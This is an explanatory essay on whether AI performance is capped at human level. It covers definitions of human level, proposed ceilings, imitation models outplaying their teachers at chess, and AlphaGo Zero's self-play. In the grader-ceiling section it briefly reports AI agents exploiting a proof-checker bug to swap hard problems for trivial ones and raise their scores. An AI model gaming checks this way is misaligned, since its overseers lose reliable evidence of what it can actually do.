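# Whether AI Is Bounded at Human Level: Feedback, Checkable Domains and the Limits of Performance

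## What "human level" means and what could bound it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is bounded at human level if it cannot do a task better than the people who do it best. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good supposed that a machine could do better, and he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Some people who hold the opposite view reason that a copy cannot outdo its original, since people built AI and it learned much of what it does from human work. Others think that people already perform many tasks about as well as anything could.

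*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind survey of routes beyond human-level AI, argues that AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together. Sceptics of AI progress now mostly argue about other questions. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), who is broadly sympathetic to them, observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that their strongest arguments dispute the speed and scale of what is coming but not its direction. These general views don't settle much about particular tasks. Whether AI can surpass humans may differ between chess, medicine and novel-writing, and in each case it depends on which humans the AI has to beat and what is supposed to limit it.

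### Which humans?

"Human level" means the performance of a stated group of people on a stated task, and writers on AI have picked very different groups. Genewein and colleagues use the median person as their bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system with roughly the breadth of a human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" instead. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, count only people who have the skill in question, so they compare a system's English prose with that of literate, fluent adults. They call a system competent if it reaches the 50th percentile of those people, expert at the 90th, exceptional at the 99th, and superhuman if it outperforms all of them. The best team of people with good tools would be a still higher bar.

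A system can score above one human reference point and far below another. Researchers who trained programs to play Atari video games long reported scores on a scale where 0% was random play and 100% was a "human baseline". *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) pointed out that this baseline was a beginner's. Rainbow, a well-known program of the time, had a median score of about 200%, which made it "superhuman" compared with the beginner, but the median human world record was about 4,400% on the same scale.

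Exams produce a milder form of the same confusion. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts in the relevant field average about 70%. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models score 85–88%. Those models beat the average expert on this test, but the scores don't show how they compare with the best expert, or with a group of experts who have a week and access to a library.

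*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from such cases that "human" is not a proper comparator, because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools. This is a fair objection to the phrase "human level" on its own, but it is much weaker once someone specifies the people, the task and the conditions, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report what percentage of the sample a system outperforms. They don't require a system to match the sample's top scorer, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. It is therefore easier to establish that a system is better than 99% of people than that it is better than the best person.

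Tools also make human level hard to define, because people do better work with better tools and the standard rises as tools improve. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, humans could match any machine by building that machine and using it. They rule this out by limiting the humans to the technology of 2010. Their superintelligence must outperform a team of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on one problem.

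### Superhuman at one task, and superintelligent

A system is superhuman at a task when it reliably does better than the best humans under stated conditions. A single win or a high score on a badly built test does not show this. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that language models had outperformed people at understanding text, and found that flaws in the tests favoured the models or made the comparison unfair. It concluded that the evidence did not establish whether models or humans were ahead.

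Superintelligence is a much larger claim. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people at nearly everything, from making scientific discoveries to acting wisely and dealing with others. Morris and colleagues distinguish the two ideas by grading how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. In their scheme, the chess engine Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold are superhuman but narrow, and no system in 2023 was both superhuman and general. The performance of that year's chatbots varied by task. They wrote short essays about as well as a typical skilled adult but did mathematics little better than an unskilled one.

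Success at a narrow task does not prove that a system is generally capable. Superintelligence also does not require superhuman results at every task. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two careful players always draw, so even a superintelligence could not do better than a draw against a careful human.

### How a system learns to perform

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce or predict what people did. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin this way. The model processes a vast body of text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). If it gave probability p to the word the human author wrote, its error is −log p (natural logarithm), which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce this error across trillions of words.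 The formula gives no credit for a better word than the author's. Training a chess program this way on masters' games would penalise it for preferring a stronger move to the one the master chose.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The system doesn't need a model answer to copy, so it isn't limited to imitating people. But a reward may arrive long after the action that produced it, which makes it difficult to determine which of many steps to reinforce. The system must also sometimes try actions that may fail, because it will never find anything better if it only repeats what has worked so far.

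In a feedback loop, a system attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the scores are used to improve the next attempts. The standard example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It plays against copies of itself, and the rules of the game determine who won. Its neural network suggests promising moves, then a search plays out many continuations and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training teaches the network to suggest the moves the search found, so the next search starts from better suggestions and can find even better moves.

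Genewein and colleagues see a possible counterpart in language models, in which one model spends extra computation improving its answers and the next model is trained on the improved answers. They also cite evidence that a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output stops improving or gets worse. Such a loop needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Current language models combine imitation and reinforcement learning, and the later stages of training, which include much of the reinforcement learning, have begun to use as much computing power as the original imitation stage, or more.

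### Four proposed ceilings

A ceiling is a level that a system cannot pass, for a stated reason. People who expect machines to stop at human level tend to have one of four reasons in mind, and different evidence counts against each. They often switch between these reasons during an argument.

The data ceiling is the claim that a system cannot exceed the human work it learned from. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton hold a version of it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that imitation in isolation "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence", and they expect superhuman ability to come from systems that learn mainly from their own experience. An experimenter could refute the claim by training a system purely by imitation on people of known skill and showing that it reliably beats every one of them. A system that also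 learned by reinforcement would not be a counterexample, because the claim does not cover it.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a subtler form, the "abstraction barrier", which one of them, Alexander Lerchner, formulated. According to this hypothesis, a model can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones from raw data. They imagine a modern model trained on the same amount of text as now, but only on pre-Newtonian science, and think it would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity by reasoning. This is only a thought experiment. If a model did form a concept that was absent from its training data, that would be strong evidence against the barrier.

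The grader ceiling is the claim that a system cannot exceed whoever judges it. Suppose an expert judges each proposed action. An action that is better than the expert can appreciate gets a low mark, and training steers the system away from it. Silver and Sutton call the usual result an "impenetrable ceiling", in a passage that *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) reproduces. The argument is sound for a grader who goes by opinion and never sees the outcome, but it cannot be true of all graders. A short program that recognises checkmate has no skill at chess, yet a grader of that kind was enough for AlphaZero to surpass every human player.

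A system that learned only from a grader's scores and then beat that grader at the task would show that the grader's ability is not an upper bound, provided the measure of performance did not depend on the same scores. The measure must be independent because scores can rise without any improvement at the task, as happened in an experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe. A group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick, raising their scores without getting better at mathematics.

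The task ceiling is a limit set by the work itself, and the best humans may already perform about as well as anyone could. Tic-tac-toe clearly has such a ceiling, while multiplying large numbers had none near human ability. *Intermediate Superintelligence* raises the possibility that most valuable work is closer to tic-tac-toe. It notes that computers beat people by an astronomical factor at multiplication, by a smaller but decisive margin at chess, and, when the essay was written, not at all at software engineering or writing novels. It asks whether greater intelligence brings diminishing returns on complex, open-ended problems, with humans already near the point where more of it adds little, but leaves the question open. The evidence from software engineering is now outdated, since Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI achievements the translation of a 500,000-line program from one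 programming language to another in under two weeks.

One reliable performance above the best human's refutes a claimed task ceiling at human level. Supporting such a claim is harder, because a machine that fails to surpass humans may just be a poor machine. It requires either a proof that some score is the best possible or a good estimate of how much of the outcome nobody could predict.

The last possible bound is a physical ceiling, meaning that physics or biology leaves no room above the human brain. Physical limits do exist. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and the time that real-world experiments take, among others. But to bound AI at the human level, such a limit would have to fall at that level, and they say that their list does not easily predict whether a given capability is possible.

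*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives a rough calculation against the idea that human level is a physical limit. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if imitating one firing took a thousand transistor steps in a row, a machine could imitate a million firings a second, ten thousand times the neuron's rate. The thousand is a guess, and the calculation concerns only the speed of thought, not its quality. It does show that the brain is far below the physical limit on speed, which matters to thinking. For any particular task, a machine that outperforms people is a simpler refutation, because it shows that better performance is physically possible.

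### Measuring a margin above humans

Games allow more than a verdict of better or worse, because players meet repeatedly and each meeting has an agreed result. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turns those results into a scale. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, then the share of the points that A should expect is

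expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

Suppose B is rated 750 points above A. A's expected score is then 1/(1 + 10^(750/400)), which is about 1/76, or 1.3%. Over a hundred games, A can expect two or three draws, or a single win, and will lose nearly all the others.

| Rating gap | Weaker side's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9.1% |
| 750 | 1.3% |

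The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary and a rating of 3000 is not "twice" a rating of 1500. Each 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. The scale can extend past the best human: if one program is rated 400 points above the human champion and a second is rated 400 above the first, the second is rated 800 above the champion, even if it never plays the champion. This assumes that differences in strength add up along a chain of opponents, and it requires enough games to link the machines' ratings to the humans'.

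The formula requires head-to-head contests with a winner decided by rule, and most work has none. Two doctors or two novelists, for example, do not play each other. People can vote between two pieces of work, but the resulting ratings measure what the voters prefer, which brings back the grader ceiling. Tests with a fixed number of questions have a top mark, so they cannot show how far apart two systems are once both reach it. A test may also measure the wrong thing. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that GPT-4's high marks on the bar examination did not show that it could practise law. The same paper finds no fully satisfactory method for evaluating a system where it outdoes the collective efforts of humanity.

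Researchers have built substitute scales that use people as the unit of measurement. Romero and colleagues place a task at level −log p, where p is the estimated share of the world's population that could do it. In base 10, a task that one person in a thousand can do is at level 3. The research organisation METR rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time, measured in the hours skilled humans need to do them. According to Williams, that length has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Both scales can be used to track a system through the human range, but not to rate a task that no living person can do, because p is then zero and there are no human hours to count.

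## Whether a system trained on human work can exceed its teachers

The argument for a data ceiling is that a language model learns to match what people write, and what people write shows at most human ability, so the model can have at most human ability. Practitioners still state this conclusion as fact. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator.

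The argument that a system trained on human work cannot exceed its teachers rests on incentives. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* describes this argument for an imagined future language model, then rejects it. According to the argument, the model could predict the internet by modelling the people who wrote it, so training would never reward it for exceeding their knowledge. For example, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it is not in the text, and working it out would not improve the model's predictions.

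Under some assumptions the conclusion is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider k experts who are equally likely to answer any given question, and a model that has learned their pooled answers perfectly. The probability the model gives to each answer is then the average of the experts' probabilities. If the model picks its answers at random with those probabilities, its expected score R is the average of the experts' expected scores:

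R(model) = (R1 + R2 + … + Rk) / k.

If a model picks answers at random, in the same proportions as the experts it learned from, its expected score is the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. This proof does not apply if the model chooses its answers in another way.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose five advisers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

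10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84.

If 25 advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If five advisers with the same accuracy always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each adviser. Suppose instead that all the advisers share a misconception on 15% of the questions and err independently on the rest, each averaging 70% overall. A majority of five is then right about 81% of the time, and adding more advisers cannot raise that above 85%. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each adviser is right only 40% of the time and errs independently, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

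A language model can take such a vote without polling anyone, because it has learned from many people's answers and gives the highest probability to the most common one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours that answer. At temperature 1, the model picks answers in proportion to their probabilities. For any other temperature T, the software first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three chess moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first rises to about 66% at temperature 0.5 and to more than 99% at temperature 0.1. At temperatures close to zero, the model nearly always plays the most popular move.

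Zhang and colleagues tested whether this is enough to lift a model above its teachers. They trained several small language models to predict the text of game records, drawing on about a billion human games from Lichess, a free chess site. Each model trained only on games by players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers gave the models no board, no rules and no information about the players' strength. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at weak settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

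The chess models that outperformed the players they had learned from did so only at low sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The researchers put the first model's rating nearer 1450, which is still 450 points above the strongest players in its training data. Lichess uses a rating system related to Elo, and under the Elo formula a player with a 450-point lead should take about 93% of the points.

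Chess models that learned only by imitation outplayed all their teachers, which is a counterexample to the simple claim that training data sets a ceiling on performance. The comparison with people is somewhat indirect, because the models played Stockfish, whose rating came from games against bots that imitate humans. The result therefore relies on differences in strength adding up from humans to bots to Stockfish to the models.

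Most of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's evaluation, the lowest temperature improved the 1000 model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly until one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different places, only a minority blunder in any one position, and the most common move is decent.

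The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. As this explanation predicts, they found that the stronger players' moves varied less, but they could measure this only in positions that recur often, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

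The essay *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* treats the result as a way of extracting knowledge a crowd already has, rather than a step towards machine reasoning. Zhang and colleagues similarly write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Teachers who share their mistakes

How much a model can gain from averaging depends on how far its teachers' errors overlap. For numerical estimates, suppose that n people make errors of the same typical size, that these errors average to zero over many questions, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The typical error of their average, as a fraction of one person's, is

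√(r + (1 − r)/n).

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three AI models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. By the formula, averaging three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 removes about a third of the typical error, while averaging the three models removes 8%. Averaging more such people would reduce the error further, but never below 45% of one person's typical error.

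The result was starker in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. These results suggest that people are better teachers than models, at least for averaging, and that averaging would help less if the training set were full of model-written text.

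A language model won't necessarily learn a widespread misconception if the people who hold it seldom write about the subject. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with invented facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have seen before. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and believed falsehoods about the rest, then trained language models on what these experts wrote.

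When the experts' errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts was right about more than 80%. The most common answer can be correct even when most experts are wrong, because the wrong answers are spread over many alternatives. In another version, each expert knew 10% or even 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about their own area. With enough of these experts, the model was nearly perfectly accurate.

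The second effect requires people who know a subject to write more about it than people who don't. Tom Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that this is not always so. He says a model will answer questions about water like a hydrologist, but it will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that none of their experts could answer. One expert might know which country a town is in, and another might know that country's currency, but neither could name the town's currency. A model trained on both experts' writing answered 34% of these questions correctly, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. Each step was then a fact that some expert knew, so the model only had to recall two facts in a row. The researchers leave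 out what they call "skill discovery", and their models never had to find a fact that no expert knew.

### Why predicting can be harder than writing

A model that averages or combines its teachers' work still relies on what they collectively knew. Yudkowsky argues more radically in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text can itself require more than human ability. Whatever words a person writes are human text, but the model has to give a high probability to the exact word that a particular person chose.

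One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. To write a line, someone picks 83 and 97, multiplies them, and types "8051, 83, 97". A predictor is given 8051 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. When the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but no publicly known method can factor the product in a reasonable time.

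A model trained on human text also has to predict human mistakes. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who plays a particular person and has to guess which errors that person would make. Guessing correctly doesn't mean she is equally prone to error. People may also spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per word.

Experiments confirm that writing and predicting are different skills. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports that people guessing the next word or word fragment in ordinary web text did consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-2-large. Imitation training had made that model superhuman at predicting text, even though it wrote far worse than a competent adult.

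This advantage may be of limited use. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the advantage might come from the models' larger store of general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still be bad at planning. Errors might also accumulate when a model writes at length, because it continues from its own mistakes and drifts away from the human text it learned to predict. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* attributes this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The machine translation of a 500,000-line program suggests that the drift is manageable, at least in systems also trained with reinforcement learning.

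Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that a model has to understand the thoughts and feelings behind people's actions to predict them well. He said one could then ask the model what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do, and it should be able to extrapolate, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He offered no experiment in support. The chess models don't test the idea either, because they weren't given players' ratings, so nobody could ask the 1000 model for an 1800-rated player's move.

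### What the text records

People wrote or uploaded the text on the internet, but much of it shows more than human ability. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of games between chess engines. A model that predicted these games well would have to find moves as strong as Stockfish's, which are far stronger than any human's. It would exceed people without exceeding its teachers, which in this case are the engines.

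Other texts record how the world behaved. Scientists run an experiment because they cannot be sure of its outcome, then write down what happened. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* imagines doctors keeping case histories of a disease that nobody understands. The doctors can note that a patient with a cough later developed a fever without having a theory of the disease, but a model would need something like a theory to predict the fever reliably.

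Language models can sometimes predict research findings better than researchers. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), they were about three times as accurate as human scientists at predicting interactions involving racial inequality, which was one part of the task. But language models are usually also trained with reinforcement learning, so this result can't be credited to imitation alone.

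In the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes a model that must predict the positions of Mars in the journal of the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe never found the laws behind his observations, but Johannes Kepler later used the observations to discover that planets move in ellipses, which led to Newton's theory of gravity. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the model helped it calculate the planet's path, whether or not Brahe understood that path.

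Cunningham adds that ordinary questions might not bring out such knowledge. A model asked where Venus will be on 16 June would answer with the theory that people in its data believed, but it might use the true pattern if asked to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the one with Brahe's journal. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which should have been easy for a model that had learned Newton's mechanics. Its answers followed a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data they gave it. *From Kepler to Newton*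 (2026) reports that even a model the size of GPT-2, trained on as many as 20 billion tokens, did not learn the law of gravity.

Training rewarded the transformer for predicting positions, and it got good at this without making Newton's discovery. Training can therefore reward an insight without producing it. Even when a better prediction is possible, the network may be too small or have too little data to find it. Yudkowsky concedes that language models will not learn to factor large numbers, even though this would improve their predictions. His critics reply that he gives no reason to expect current architectures to become good enough at prediction for the argument to matter. He explains in the same discussion that he was only rebutting the inference that, because AI trains on human text, it can't learn abilities humans lack. His examples refute that inference, but they don't show how far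 above people any actual model will get.

### When people judge instead of demonstrate

Developers usually train a model further after it has learned to imitate human work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argues that the grader ceiling limits this process.

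Cunningham replies, in effect, that people can judge better than they can perform. Much of their knowledge is tacit, so they can recognise a good answer without being able to state what they know or produce the answer themselves. He cites a model trained on human ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he warns that the human writers may not have been trying to meet the raters' criteria, which would make the comparison unfair. If Cunningham is right, human feedback raises the limit from what people can do to what they can recognise. Removing the human judge requires another source of feedback, such as a program that checks answers or the result of a game a system plays against itself.

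### How far imitation alone has gone

Cunningham's scale of superhuman performance has four standards: a smaller error than the average person, than the average of everyone's answers, than the best single person, or than whichever person is best on each question. He thinks imitation can easily meet all but the last. In 2023 he knew of no question that a language model could reliably answer but no human could.

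Two of Zhang and colleagues' chess models beat the best of their teachers. The model trained on players rated 1000 led them by about 450 points, and the model trained on players rated 1300 led by about 200. A model trained on players rated 1500, still an amateur standard, had no such lead. Abreu and colleagues' model answered some questions that none of its teachers could, but anyone who knew both of the facts involved could have answered them too. Small language models predicted text better than people in general, but hardly anyone practises that task.

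More impressive examples usually involve more than imitation. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned from human games of Go and then beat the best players, but AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the idea that these models merely give "the average of the internet", and one of its main examples is AlphaEvolve, which improved on the best known solutions to several mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve combines a language model with a program that scores the model's proposals.

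Imitation can therefore produce a system better than anyone it learned from. These experiments do not refute Silver and Sutton's claim that imitation in isolation is unlikely to achieve superhuman intelligence, because none produced a system that beat the best humans at something people try hard to do well.

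## How chess and Go programs passed every human player

People asked whether a machine could outperform its designer long before anyone trained one on human text. Board games were a natural test because the designer could play against the machine. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) supposed that a chess machine might sometimes beat the designer of its program.

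### Can a machine outplay its designer?

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), asked in the title of a 1952 article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* He connected the question with an old argument for the existence of God, which assumes that a thing cannot contain more design than its maker put into it. According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a collection of Ashby's papers, his answer was that a machine that can use information from its own experience can end up with more design than its designer supplied, because the environment supplies the rest.

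Ashby's "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", in the same collection, responds to the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than its designer can. Ashby replies that a medieval engineer could likewise have argued that no machine worked by a man could put out more work than he put in. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because the coal supplies the energy.

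Ashby thought that choices could be amplified like this too. Suppose he chooses between two plumbers, which takes one bit of information. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer can specify what counts as a solution and leave a machine to find one among possibilities the designer never considered. This answers the critic in principle, but a board game has far too many possibilities for a machine to try them at random.

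Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers (draughts) than the person who wrote its program. Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up weighted features, such as how freely each side could move. Samuel supplied 38 features in addition to the piece count, and the program selected 16 of them and set their weights.

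The program learned by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. Samuel trained Alpha's score for the current position to match the score it got by looking several moves ahead, which was more trustworthy. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, the program drastically changed Alpha's weights in case it was stuck. After 28 games, the program had become "a better-than-average player", but was still far from a champion.

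The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, took the checkers programs as evidence that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that a learning program could defeat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours, and that its opponents found its tactics original. He rejected the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He still expected the brain to keep some advantage for a long time, though at an ever higher level of thought.

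Samuel replied four months later in the same journal, *Science*. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. The remark is surprising because he had written that a program could learn to outplay its author, but most of the passage is about will and intention. He argued that the program had no aims beyond those he gave it and followed rules he had written.

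Even if Samuel was right about that, he could still be wrong about skill. He didn't know the weights that made his checkers program strong, so he could not have put them in. But he had supplied the features, and had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. A sceptic in 1960 could therefore still say the program was only rearranging human ideas about checkers.

In 1981, commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel still thought Wiener's fears of automation were excessive, but he expected computers to enter many domains that Wiener had considered closed to them.

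### How self-play improves a program

Machines first passed the best human chess players with a lot of human help. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined fast search with features that strong players had helped to design. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It began with random moves and was given only the rules of Go.

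AlphaGo Zero repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each possible move, along with an estimate v of which player will win.
2. A search then explores the position in 1,600 short simulations. Each one follows moves that the network thinks likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the average value of every move on the way there. Better moves attract more simulations, and the share that each move attracts becomes its new probability, π.
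3. The program uses π to choose a move, then does the same for the other side, and continues until the game is over. The rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The quantity that training reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme settings of the network. The sum runs over the possible moves. It is the same kind of error that trains a language model, except that the network has to predict the choice of the search instead of the choice of a person.

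Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search tries mostly A at first, but the positions that follow A look worse and worse, while those that follow B look good. After 1,600 simulations, A might have had 300 visits and B 1,200. Training then pushes the probability of B from 10% towards 75%, its share of the visits. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with B and can use its simulations to look for the best follow-up.

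This works only if the search chooses better moves than the network would alone. Silver and colleagues found that the finished network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it used the search.

The network does not need human examples because it can still learn from the rules, which determine what positions can follow from each position and who has won at the end. Even games of random moves eventually finish, so the network can begin by learning to recognise positions that are almost won. A search from a few moves earlier can then reach those positions and rely on the network's evaluation of them, so the network can learn to judge the earlier positions too.

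Like Samuel's program, AlphaGo Zero trained a quick judgement to agree with a slower and better one. But it had no list of features chosen by people, so its network had to learn how to represent what mattered on the board.

The cycle was not guaranteed to keep producing improvements. Samuel's first experiments had been erratic, and earlier research suggested that a program learning from self-play might keep returning to earlier strategies or forget what it had learned. AlphaGo Zero therefore adopted a new network only if it won at least 55% of games against the old one, a test much like Samuel's contests between Alpha and Beta. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped this test and still reached a similar strength each time the researchers repeated the training.

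### How far the programs went

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

The researchers then trained a larger version for 40 days, over 29 million games, and compared it with the earlier programs.

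| Program | Rating | Result against people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, without search | 3,055 | |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | |

These ratings come from games between programs, so they can't give AlphaGo Zero's exact margin over the best human. They do seem consistent with one another. The 327-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master implies that AlphaGo Zero should win about 87 of 100 games, and it won 89.

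Silver and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on the data ceiling. They trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. At first it played better than the self-taught network, and it remained better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours. Since the two networks had the same design, the difference came from what each had learned from.

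AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go, with a separate network for each game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results in 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

| Game | Length of training | Time taken to overtake an earlier program | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
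| Shogi | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

The short training times partly reflect the amount of hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, so nine hours of training was equivalent to about five years on one chip.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier match in which AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, and both programs had exactly one minute per move. For the 2018 match, Stockfish had the same number of processor cores as in the computer chess championship, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also won matches against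 a newer Stockfish and against a version with a strong library of openings.

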